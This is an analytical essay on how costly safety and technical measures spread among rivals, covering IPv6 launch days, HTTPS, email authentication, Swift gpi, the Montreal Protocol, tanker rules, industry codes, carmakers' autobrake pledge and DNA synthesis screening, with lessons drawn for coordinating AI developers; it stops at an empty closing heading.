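Every device on the Internet needs an address, and the original system, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion. Engineers published its replacement, IPv6, in December 1995. A computer that uses only one system can't communicate directly with one that uses only the other, so early adopters had to keep IPv4 running as well. They gained almost nothing from IPv6, since they could already reach everyone over IPv4. Network operators also made IPv4 addresses last longer by letting many devices share one.

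In *Network Technology Adoption*, a talk based on a decade of research, Guérin (2018) called the period up to 2009 one of stagnation for IPv6. That year, only 515 of about 23,000 networks announced any IPv6 addresses. Internet providers saw no need for IPv6, website operators saw no users who had it, and equipment makers saw no demand. Even among the websites that offered IPv6, barely 40% worked as well over it as over IPv4.

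Websites had reason to fear switching on IPv6 before their rivals did. A few users had computers or home routers that tried to use IPv6 but couldn't, so a site that switched it on would appear slow or broken to them. *IAB Plenary Tackles IPv6, Privacy Issues* (Marsan, 2011) reports that Facebook put the share of such users at about 0.03% before June 2011. That was roughly 150,000 Facebook users, and a rival's site that hadn't switched on IPv6 would still have worked for them. Users with working IPv6 could already reach Facebook over IPv4.

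The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the Internet's development, persuaded the rivals to switch together. On 8 June 2011, World IPv6 Day, Google, Facebook, Yahoo and others turned on IPv6 for 24 hours. Nearly 400 organisations did so on their main services, according to the Internet Society's *Successful World IPv6 Day Demonstrates Global Readiness for IPv6* (2011). The organisers announced in advance how they would measure the results, and everyone could switch back at the end of the day. A user whose connection failed would have had trouble with several of the world's biggest sites at once, and so would have had less reason to blame any one of them.

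The date also served as a deadline. Phil Roberts of the Internet Society wrote that it sped up the work of many organisations, and that smaller participants wanted to appear alongside the largest ones. KDDI, a Japanese provider, gave IPv6 to 15% of its users in the five weeks before the event. Facebook and Yahoo used the approaching date to warn people with faulty connections.

Nothing serious went wrong, and about two-thirds of the roughly 430 sites that the Internet Society monitored left IPv6 on afterwards. Yahoo turned it off. Its engineers had run into problems with nearly every supplier's equipment, and at the peak only 0.229% of its users had connected over IPv6. Marsan reported that Igor Gashinsky, a Yahoo engineer, told a meeting of Internet engineers that this was "a lot of work for 0.229 percent of our users".

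A technical fix may have mattered as much as the shared date. Google had changed Chrome to fall back quickly to IPv4 when IPv6 failed, which cut broken connections by 80 to 90%. This removed most of the risk of adopting IPv6, even for a website that acted alone.

A year later, at World IPv6 Launch, participants switched IPv6 on for good. They included the four most visited websites, as well as router makers and Internet providers, according to the Internet Society (2012). Yahoo was among them this time. Large providers agreed to a modest target of enabling IPv6 for at least 1% of their users.

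### How much the events changed

On World IPv6 Day, 0.20% of Facebook's users connected over IPv6. *IPv6 Deployment Passes Another Milestone* (Ford, 2022) reported that more than 40% of Google's users were connecting over IPv6, up from 35% a year earlier. That share reached 50% in spring 2026, according to APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026).

Other measures are lower. APNIC weights its results by each country's number of Internet users and gets a worldwide figure of 42%. In *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, Randy Bush (2026) objected that Google's figure mostly reflects people watching videos, and reported that IPv6 made up only about 10% of traffic at a large exchange point in Seattle. Exchange points miss much of the traffic that big content companies deliver from inside providers' networks, so the Seattle figure probably understates ordinary people's use.

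It is hard to say how much of the growth came from the two events. The world was running out of unused IPv4 addresses at the same time, and there is no second Internet without a World IPv6 Day to compare. Guérin's counts give a mixed picture:

| | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 | Growth 2009–2011 | Growth 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks announcing IPv6 addresses | 515 | 1,183 | 2,419 | 2.3 times | 2.0 times |
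| Links between networks that carry IPv6 | 1,904 | 2,738 | 8,881 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |

After the events, the number of IPv6 networks grew no faster than before, but the connections between them increased much faster. This would make sense if the events mainly led organisations to take IPv6 seriously when they had already started using it.

Thaler calls both events successes and largely credits the Internet Society for the second, but reports that use rose significantly only some years after regions ran out of IPv4 addresses. Addresses that had been free now had a market price, so fast-growing companies, which needed more of them, had the most to gain from IPv6. APNIC gives the example of Reliance Jio, an Indian mobile operator that built its network around IPv6 from early on. Older providers with plenty of IPv4 addresses and equipment had much less reason to hurry. Tax incentives in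 South Korea and Japan, and mandates in Belgium and Singapore, had little effect because few of them were worth enough to change a company's decision.

Adoption also never grew as fast as one would expect after reaching a critical mass. Google's figure rose by 5 percentage points in the year to April 2022, but by an average of only 2.5 points a year from then until 2026. Each provider still seems to base its decision mainly on its own need for addresses.

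For AI companies, the trial day is probably the most useful part of this history. A trial suits measures that companies avoid for fear of losing an unknown number of customers. Rivals could apply such a measure together for a fixed period, publish the results and then decide whether to keep it. Websites found out within hours whether IPv6 drove users away, but AI companies might need to try a stricter release procedure on one or two whole models to learn its effect. A trial also can't make a measure beneficial if it isn't already, as Yahoo's first response showed.

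### Web encryption: cheaper to adopt, costlier to refuse

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website and confirms that the site is the one named in the address. In 2006, a website owner had to pay between $20 and almost $1,000 for the necessary certificate, and encryption used a lot of computing power. Ozment and Schechter reported that fewer than 300,000 certificates were in use, when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

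Many of the certificates belonged to shops and banks, because Visa and Mastercard required online merchants to use HTTPS. This partial mandate didn't lead the rest of the web to adopt it, since a news site gained nothing when a shop encrypted its payment page. Even the shops were only partly protected, because browsers opened the unencrypted version of a site by default and most users didn't notice whether encryption was on.

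Later changes made encryption more attractive to site owners. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate issuer, opened to the public in December 2015 and offered free certificates that a server could obtain and renew automatically. In 2017, Chrome and Firefox started to warn users about unencrypted pages that asked for passwords, and in July 2018 Chrome began labelling every unencrypted page "Not secure". The main browsers also supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's basic protocol, only over encrypted connections. This was bundling in Ozment and Schechter's sense, because it gave site owners who cared only about speed a reason to encrypt.

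The share of pages loaded by Firefox users that were encrypted rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to about 80% by early 2020. The first figure is high because the largest websites, including Google and Facebook, had already switched without free certificates or warnings. The new measures mostly brought in the many smaller sites, where the price and trouble of installing a certificate had mattered more. Public concern about surveillance also grew in these years, among other changes, so nobody can say exactly how much each measure contributed.

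The order probably mattered. If browsers had put warnings on every unencrypted page in 2006, users would have seen them on nearly every site and learned to ignore them. By 2018, most page loads were already encrypted, so a warning stood out, and the owner of a flagged site could fix the problem for free. A cloud provider or large customer that wanted to enforce an AI safety measure could follow the same order. It could first pay for tools that make the measure cheap, and only later refuse to deal with developers that don't use them.

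### Email authentication: rules from the largest mailboxes

Anyone can put a false sender's address on an email. By 2006, engineers had two partial remedies. With the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publishes a list of the computers that may send its mail. With DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the owner's server signs each message. Ozment and Schechter noted that each made a domain's mail harder to forge even if no other domain had adopted it, provided that receivers checked the list or signature.

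But receivers still faced Bob's problem, because they couldn't safely reject mail that failed the checks while many honest senders hadn't adopted the standards. A third standard, DMARC, introduced in 2012, lets a domain's owner publish an instruction to deliver, quarantine or reject mail that fails. This is close to the public record that Ozment and Schechter had wanted. DMARC protected well-organised senders such as large banks, but others had little reason to set it up while their mail was being delivered without it.

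In October 2023, Google and Yahoo both announced that bulk senders would have to authenticate their mail from February 2024. Google applied its rule to anyone who sent about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders had to use both SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy. Google at first delayed a small share of the mail that broke the rules, then began to reject some of it in April. It later reported that, by its own count, Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Because this figure counts messages rather than senders, a few very large senders could account for much of the drop.

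By acting together, the two companies also reduced a risk to themselves. If only one had rejected a shop's receipts or an airline's tickets, its users might have blamed their mailbox provider and moved to the other. Only the two companies had to agree on the date by which millions of domains had to adopt authentication.

The rules did not require full protection, since a sender could comply with a DMARC instruction telling receivers to take no action against mail that failed the checks. This made compliance easy and gave senders time to find faults in their own systems. It also means that a count of DMARC records overstates how many domains are protected from forgery. A gatekeeper for AI safety would face the same choice between a low standard that nearly everyone can meet and a high one that blocks useful products.

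### Payment tracking: a founding group, then a requirement

An international payment often passes through several banks, and for decades neither the sender nor the first bank could easily find out where it was. Swift, a cooperative owned by its member banks, carries the payment messages between them. Its global payments innovation service, gpi, gives each payment a tracking reference and commits banks to same-day transfers and clear fees. A bank that adopts gpi alone can't tell a customer much about a payment's progress, because the other banks handling the payment have to report what they have done.

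Swift started its payment-tracking service with a pilot group of 15 banks that handled more than 30% of cross-border payments (Swift, 2016). These banks had to adapt their systems before most of the banks they dealt with had done so, but they could at least track payments among themselves. The service opened in January 2017. By mid-February, 12 banks were using it and nearly 100 had signed up, according to Swift's *Corporate treasurers around the world are getting a better cross-border payments experience* (2017).

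The table gives the share of Swift's cross-border payment traffic that used gpi, as the cooperative reported it.

| Date | Share using gpi | What Swift did around that time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2018 | 15% | Continued to recruit banks |
| May 2018 | 25% | Announced in June that all banks would move to gpi by the end of 2020 |
| December 2018 | 55% | Had put the tracking reference in all banks' payment messages since November |
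| 2019 | 65% | Extended tracking to banks that hadn't joined |

The May figure comes from Swift's *A quarter of all cross-border payments now over gpi* (2018), the December figure from Swift (2018), the first figure from Swift (2019) and the last from Swift (2020).

The founding cohort and the banks that followed it brought gpi to a quarter of traffic in about 15 months. The share then more than doubled in seven months, after Swift had told every bank that the change was coming. Swift says that putting the reference in all payments also drove more banks to join, though the reference had been in all payments for only about a month by then. The figures can't separate these effects from ordinary growth, and they come from press releases that promote the service. By November 2020, Swift no longer relied on persuasion, and its *Universal Confirmations* told supervised banks that they now had to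 confirm when a payment reached the recipient's account.

Kikuchi (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems*, argues that the founders set off a cascade of adoption. The study covers 17 of the world's most important banks and counts the days from 1 February 2017 until each adopted gpi. It uses each bank's location and business links to estimate an "amplification factor", which is how strongly its adoption would affect the others. Banks with higher factors tended to adopt earlier (correlation −0.69). Five founders, 29% of the sample, accounted for 39% of the total amplification, which Kikuchi considers enough to exceed the critical mass.

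The evidence for a cascade is weak. Kikuchi assumes that the group reached critical mass on the first day and doesn't test any other date. If each adoption had then encouraged others, the pace should have increased, but it slowed. Six banks joined in the next 100 days, and the last six took about another 200. The link between a bank's influence and its adoption date also stops being statistically significant once the analysis controls for the bank's size. Large banks may have had more staff and money for the project.

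The sample of 17 banks is also too small for the most detailed version of the analysis, which estimates six separate effects, including those of the chief executive's age and tenure. All 17 adopted within 305 days, so the study can't show how banks that adopt differ from banks that don't. The adoption dates are also in some doubt. Kikuchi's five founders are Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, HSBC, Mitsubishi UFJ and BNP Paribas, but only Citi is among the 12 banks that Swift named as live in February 2017. All five are on an earlier list of banks that had signed up, published by the payments news site PYMNTS, so the study may have counted signing up as adoption.

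### Numbers, lone adopters and gatekeepers

The four cases differ in several ways that affect how a measure spreads.

| | Who had to adopt | Benefit to a lone adopter | Gatekeeper | How adoption spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | Tens of thousands of networks and millions of websites | Almost none, unless it was short of IPv4 addresses | None | Shared trial and launch, then gradual uptake |
| HTTPS | Millions of websites | Protection for visitors who noticed | Browser makers | Partial mandate, free certificates, then warnings |
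| Email authentication | Millions of domains | Some protection against forgery | Large mailbox providers | Gradual uptake, then a requirement |
| Swift gpi | About 10,000 banks | Very little | Swift | Founding cohort, then a requirement |

IPv6, the case without a gatekeeper, was the slowest. It took almost 15 years from the trial day to reach half of Google's users, while gpi passed half of Swift's traffic in less than two years. Part of the difference must be due to cost, since a bank could join gpi without replacing its network, but four cases are too few to tell how much.

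The large number of adopters mattered less when a few gatekeepers could press everyone to adopt. The gatekeepers could do this because adopters needed them and because they could easily check compliance. A browser can detect whether a page is encrypted, a mailbox provider can test a signature in a fraction of a second, and Swift can see whether a bank has sent its confirmation. Nobody can check as easily whether an AI company tested a model thoroughly or guards its weights well. A gatekeeper for AI would have to rely on inspectors or limit itself to what it can observe.

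AI developers depend on other companies, particularly suppliers of chips and cloud computing. But some of the largest cloud providers also build AI models or own shares in companies that do. They would profit from a rule that burdened competitors more than themselves, and they might hesitate to turn away a developer whose success makes them money. Swift's requirements were easier to accept because its members own it jointly.

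There are so few leading AI companies that a convener may be able to coordinate them, whereas only a gatekeeper could coordinate millions of websites. The Internet Society had no power over Google or Facebook, but it offered them a date, a common way to measure the results and the assurance that rivals would take the same risk. This was enough because the companies mainly feared acting alone. A convener would achieve much less in a free-rider problem, for which legal mandates and treaties have a longer record.

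### Transitions that never started

The known cases probably make cohorts and shared dates look more successful than they are, because people write histories of changes that happened or failed in public. If a convener approaches five companies and they all decline, there is usually no launch, data or report. Thaler acknowledges choosing only a sample of cases, enough to support the document's conclusions. The sample includes failures, but only of technologies that already had a published standard.

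Guérin and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by drawing standards from the Internet's official records instead of picking famous ones. In a random sample of 200, about 60% had succeeded, meaning that most of their intended users had adopted them. In a statistical analysis of 251 standards, failure was more likely when a new standard had to displace an established one or didn't work with its own earlier version. Standards that made other technologies more useful were more likely to succeed.

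The analysis gave IPv6 a 1.5% chance of success. It gave a 75% chance to a hypothetical version that worked with IPv4, could spread gradually and required no changes to other protocols. The real IPv6 has nevertheless reached about half of users. The estimate may have been too low because the method ignored the growing shortage of IPv4 addresses. A measure with poor prospects can still spread if the alternative becomes expensive enough.

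Even this sample leaves out every proposal that was abandoned before engineers agreed on a standard, and it gives little evidence of how often organisers tried and failed to assemble a first group of adopters. A better record would be fairly easy to keep for AI safety measures. An organiser could note which companies it approached, what it asked them to do and why any refused, then publish the list after a few years.

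## Safety rules in hazardous industries

Companies and countries that deal with hazardous materials often have a stronger reason to hold back than the websites that switched on IPv6 together. They save money by skipping a safety measure even after everyone else has adopted it, as in version B of the ten-developer example. Governments and trade associations have tried trade bans, port inspections, mutual inspection and public pledges, with very uneven results.

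### The ozone treaty's trade ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals that cooled refrigerators and air conditioners. They also destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. A country that gave them up early had to pay for substitutes and new equipment, while every country shared the benefit. It could also lose factories to countries without limits, and some of the pollution would move with them, which economists call leakage.

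In 1987, 24 countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that set falling limits on the production and use of CFCs. It also banned members from trading CFCs, or products that used them, with non-members. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the market left to non-members shrank as more countries joined, until the remaining countries had little choice but to join too.

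The economist Scott Barrett argues that this ban turned a free-rider problem into a coordination problem. Under the Paris climate agreement, by contrast, countries pledge to cut emissions knowing that nobody will punish them if they don't, as Gorecki (2019) writes in an account of Barrett's work. Barrett (1998) had already argued that the main obstacle to international cooperation is deterring free-riders, not making members keep their promises.

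Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) set out Barrett's model of the ban, which can easily be applied to the ten developers. A developer still loses 4 by adopting, and each of the other nine still gains 1. But adopters now refuse to trade with non-adopters, and each side loses 1 for every trading relationship broken.

| Others who have adopted | No ban: adopt | No ban: stay out | With ban: adopt | With ban: stay out |
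|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | +3 | −7 | 0 |
| 6 | +2 | +6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | +3 | +7 | +1 | 0 |
| 9 | +5 | +9 | +5 | 0 |

With the ban, adopting pays once seven others have adopted. More generally, it pays once the number of other adopters exceeds

(*N* − 1)/2 + *c*/(2*g*),

where *N* is the number of actors, *c* is the net cost of adopting and *g* is what one trading relationship is worth to each side. Here that comes to 4.5 + 2 = 6.5.

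The ban makes adoption harder to start, because a lone adopter cuts itself off from everyone and loses 13 instead of 4. The negotiators dealt with this through a conditional commitment, under which the protocol could take effect only once at least 11 members accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. The ban also works only if the lost trade is valuable enough. If each trading relationship were worth less than 4/9, staying out would be the better choice even with nine adopters. This may be why Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, say that linking trade to a public good creates a coordination game "at best".

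Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol. Developed countries had phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*.

Researchers disagree about how much of this the trade ban achieved. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* gives several reasons why ozone was an easy case. People readily understood the risk of skin cancer, scientists agreed on the cause, reasonable substitutes existed, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Acting alone would have been worthwhile for some influential countries. In the 1980s, the American government estimated that cutting CFCs unilaterally would bring the United States about $1.4 trillion in benefits and cost it about $21 billion. If that estimate was even roughly right, the United States, one of the largest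 users of CFCs, had no reason to free-ride.

This is a better explanation of why rich countries started than of why poorer ones followed. India joined in 1992, after rich countries had set up a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs, so payments and the threat of exclusion were both in effect. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) puts more weight on fairness of this kind, along with flexibility and accountability. Successful threats are also hard to study because members seldom have to carry them out.

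Members had a good reason to carry out the ban, since it stopped factories from moving abroad and selling back to them. Governments may not have such a reason when they deal with other problems. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty might be neither credible nor legitimate, and preferred separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Similarly, a government that threatened to deny chips or customers to AI developers outside an agreement would have to convince them that it could bear the lost trade.

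### Tanker rules that inspectors could check

Rules for oil tankers show how much compliance can depend on whether anyone can check it. Tankers used to fill their empty cargo tanks with seawater for stability and later pump it out, along with the remaining oil. A 1954 treaty limited how much oil they could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could see them, and many crews ignored the limit. Later agreements instead required equipment, such as separate tanks for the seawater. *Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell, 1994) found that nearly all tankers complied with the equipment rules, even though the equipment was expensive. Inspectors in port could see whether a ship had it, and a ship without it risked losing access to the port.

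Double hulls spread in a similar way. A second wall between the oil and the sea makes a tanker more expensive to build and leaves less room for cargo, so an owner who adopted it early would be at a disadvantage against single-hulled rivals. After the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989, the US Congress required double hulls on tankers calling at American ports, with a long phase-out for older ships. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations body for shipping, adopted a similar rule for new tankers in 1992. Governments sped up the phase-out after two more large spills, off France and Spain.

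Barrett sees tanker rules as another case in which countries coordinated instead of relying on goodwill. A tanker earns money by serving many ports, so a single-hulled ship becomes less useful with each country that bars it. The remaining countries then have more reason to bar single-hulled ships too, because otherwise the old ships will gather in their waters. Coordination was also easier to start than under the ozone treaty, because a country that turns away risky ships protects its own coast whatever others do.

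In a study of accidents in American waters, Yip, Talley and Jin (2011) estimated that double hulls reduced the amount of oil spilled by an average of 62% for tankers and 20% for barges. It is less clear how much double hulls contributed to the decline in large spills. Tanker owners' records show that these fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about 9 in the 1980s, before the double-hull rules existed. Better navigation, inspection and liability laws presumably contributed a lot to that decline.

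### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Industry polls in the United States found that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when blame spreads like this, the whole industry often suffers for one company's failure to control itself. Nash observes that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public considers untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe.

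The Chemical Manufacturers Association introduced such a code, Responsible Care, in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that the code contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but using less paper in its offices was enough. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently broke the code but had never done so, partly because competition law restricts how far rivals can punish each other.

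Companies that took the code seriously paid for cleaner equipment, while those that didn't could benefit just as much from the industry's improved reputation. King and Lenox tested which kind of company was more typical. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 American chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, and combined the results into scores for about 1,500 companies. Of these, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

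Members were dirtier than comparable non-members to begin with, and they reduced their relative emissions more slowly. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 than before, but members improved at the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have done more to improve non-members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully and so looked dirtier than they were. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so even a member that only kept pace with the industry cut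 its emissions substantially.

Later research found a similar pattern for pollution but a much better one for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants. In a companion study, they found that members had far fewer industrial accidents. A likely reason is that an explosion, unlike routine emissions, destroys a company's own plant and puts the company's name in the news.

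King and Lenox think the code could serve as a smoke screen. If every member makes the same promise and outsiders can't check it, companies with poor records gain the most from joining. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry had by 2002 replaced the codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King concludes that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

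Who joins can also change as a programme grows. Under Climate Challenge, a US government programme of the 1990s, electric utilities made voluntary agreements to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality*, found no significant difference overall between the emission cuts of participants and non-participants, but companies that joined early cut their emissions more than those that joined late. The early joiners had been under more political pressure in their home states. Late joiners got the same public credit for less effort. So as more companies sign an AI safety pledge, their average effort could fall, unless the pledge sets a standard that late joiners also have to meet. Because companies chose when to join, however, the study can't show that joining early made them try harder.

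### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

The American nuclear industry also shared the blame for one company's accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The industry then set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could put them all out of business.

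Members had to pay for inspections, training and repairs, and let competitors' staff see their weaknesses. But they had little fear of losing customers, because most electric utilities had regional monopolies.

INPO sends teams of experts, including staff from other operators, to inspect each plant regularly. According to Rees, INPO graded the plants and revealed the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer took account of the grades, which gave poor performers a financial reason to improve. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also close a plant.

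These pressures combined at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which the commission shut down in 1987 because operators had slept on duty. INPO had been warning the owner about the plant for years. When it judged the company's recovery plan inadequate, it told the board of directors, and the chairman and president soon left. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of these cases.

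Rees considered INPO highly successful. The number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per reactor fell severalfold in the decade after 1980. But it is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Operators also had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor that shuts down less often earns more. INPO and the commission also missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

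King and Lenox attribute the difference between INPO and Responsible Care to the nuclear industry having fewer companies, weaker competition between them, and above all the commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the result. AI developers are similar in number to the nuclear operators but compete far more fiercely, so peer pressure alone would probably achieve less among them.

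Insurance might supply some of the missing pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can be particularly good at preventing catastrophic accidents, which markets give companies too little reason to avoid. Insurers can charge careless customers more, inspect them or refuse to cover them. But insurance also gives companies less reason to be careful, and insurers sometimes underprice cover to win business. Trout therefore proposes that governments require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, which did not fund the research. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) also draws on nuclear safety, but to address what happens after prevention fails. It proposes that developers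 tell each other in advance how they would respond to a warning sign, and that they have a permanent forum for doing so.

### Twenty carmakers and a deadline

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when the car is about to hit something. Twenty carmakers pledged in 2016 to fit it to at least 95% of the light vehicles they made for the American market by the production year ending in August 2023. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, brokered the agreement. Each carmaker reported its percentage every year until it reached the target.

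All 20 automakers met the deadline, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). The table combines that report's list with earlier progress reports, including IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* and *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*.

| Production year ending in August | Carmakers that reached 95% | Running total |
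|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mercedes-Benz, Tesla | 2 |
| 2019 | Audi, Volvo | 4 |
| 2020 | BMW, Hyundai, Mazda, Subaru, Toyota, Volkswagen | 10 |
| 2021 | Ford, Honda | 12 |
| 2022 | Mitsubishi, Nissan, Stellantis | 15 |
| 2023 | General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Kia, Maserati, Porsche | 20 |

Adopting early was only a small disadvantage, because the car's buyer gets much of the protection. IIHS found that these systems cut rear-end crashes by half. It expected the pledge to prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025.

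It is hard to say how many of those the pledge itself prevented. About half of the carmakers' vehicles already had the system in the year to August 2018, according to NHTSA's *10 automakers equipped most of their 2018 vehicles with automatic emergency braking*. IIHS and the magazine *Consumer Reports* also gave better ratings to cars that had it. The companies that finished three or four years early would probably have fitted it anyway. The pledge's influence is easier to see among the last to comply. In 2022, General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche still had the system in only 70 to 75% of their vehicles, and a year later they had it in 96 to 99%.

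Carmakers also did much less where the pledge required less. The deadline for heavier pickups and vans was the production year beginning in September 2025, and only 6% of General Motors' vehicles in this class had the system in 2023. The company had already met the later target, though, because that target covers all its vehicles combined and it makes relatively few heavy ones.

The technical standard was low too. A system passed if it slowed the car by 10 miles per hour in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 miles per hour, or by 5 in both. In 2023, NHTSA proposed requiring systems to avoid hitting another vehicle at up to 50 miles per hour. When the agency adopted an even stricter final rule in 2024, the carmakers' trade association challenged it in court, although the industry had fully kept its easier voluntary promise. Likewise, AI companies might all meet a voluntary standard that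 they helped to write and still resist a stricter one.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers can order custom-made DNA from specialised suppliers. A careful supplier checks whether the sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack explains the early-adopter cost from the perspective of a supplier's chief executive. Screening is expensive, delays some orders and sometimes requires turning a customer away, and a competitor that skips it may get the order instead. Screening is also close to a weakest-link measure, because a malicious buyer needs to find only one careless supplier.

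Nucleic acid screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists showed they could synthesise poliovirus. By the middle of that decade, private organisations were developing screening software for suppliers. Leading suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening procedure. These suppliers adopted screening as a group, but those outside the group faced no penalty, and Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system".

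Tests have exposed weaknesses in how suppliers screen orders. Researchers linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus in an FBI-approved exercise. In October 2025, a study in *Science* showed that screening software missed some AI-redesigned proteins. The study used only computer tests, and the software's makers released fixes before publication, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. A supplier may therefore fail a test that it passed a year earlier.

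*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, which funds work in this field. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Some suppliers would still lack these safeguards, so it also wants policies that keep buyers from finding out which ones. If 80% of suppliers screen and a malicious buyer can't tell which, the buyer's first order has an 80% chance of reaching one that does. Secrecy therefore makes partial adoption more useful, but it also makes it harder for honest customers to reward careful suppliers.

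American rules now put pressure on suppliers through their customers. A framework from April 2024 required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened, but it relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they did. In May 2025, a presidential order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came 15 months late. In the meantime, a stricter standard was due to take effect on 13 October 2026 without the guidance suppliers needed to apply it, as Ram (2026) points out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*.

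The White House issued its new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it will take full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, federally funded researchers may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up a sequence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening software and test both software and suppliers with trick orders. New machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't approved. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole institution.

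Like the Montreal trade ban, the policy gives suppliers a reason to comply, because those that refuse to screen lose access to every federally funded laboratory. But it doesn't affect suppliers that sell only to private customers, which NTI notes still have little reason to bear the cost of screening. Experts quoted in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, welcomed the policy but named other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that buyers could split an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules apply only in the United States and do not cover the many DNA-making machines already in use. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would get enough money for its new duties.

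Two bills in Congress would extend mandatory screening to private customers. The Senate bill also provides for audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole market. One would expect this from companies in version B that already pay for a measure, since a mandate would add little to their costs and remove their rivals' advantage. Suppliers abroad may follow without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that they could adopt screening to keep their American customers, much as shipowners adopted double hulls to keep access to American ports.

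### What set the successes apart

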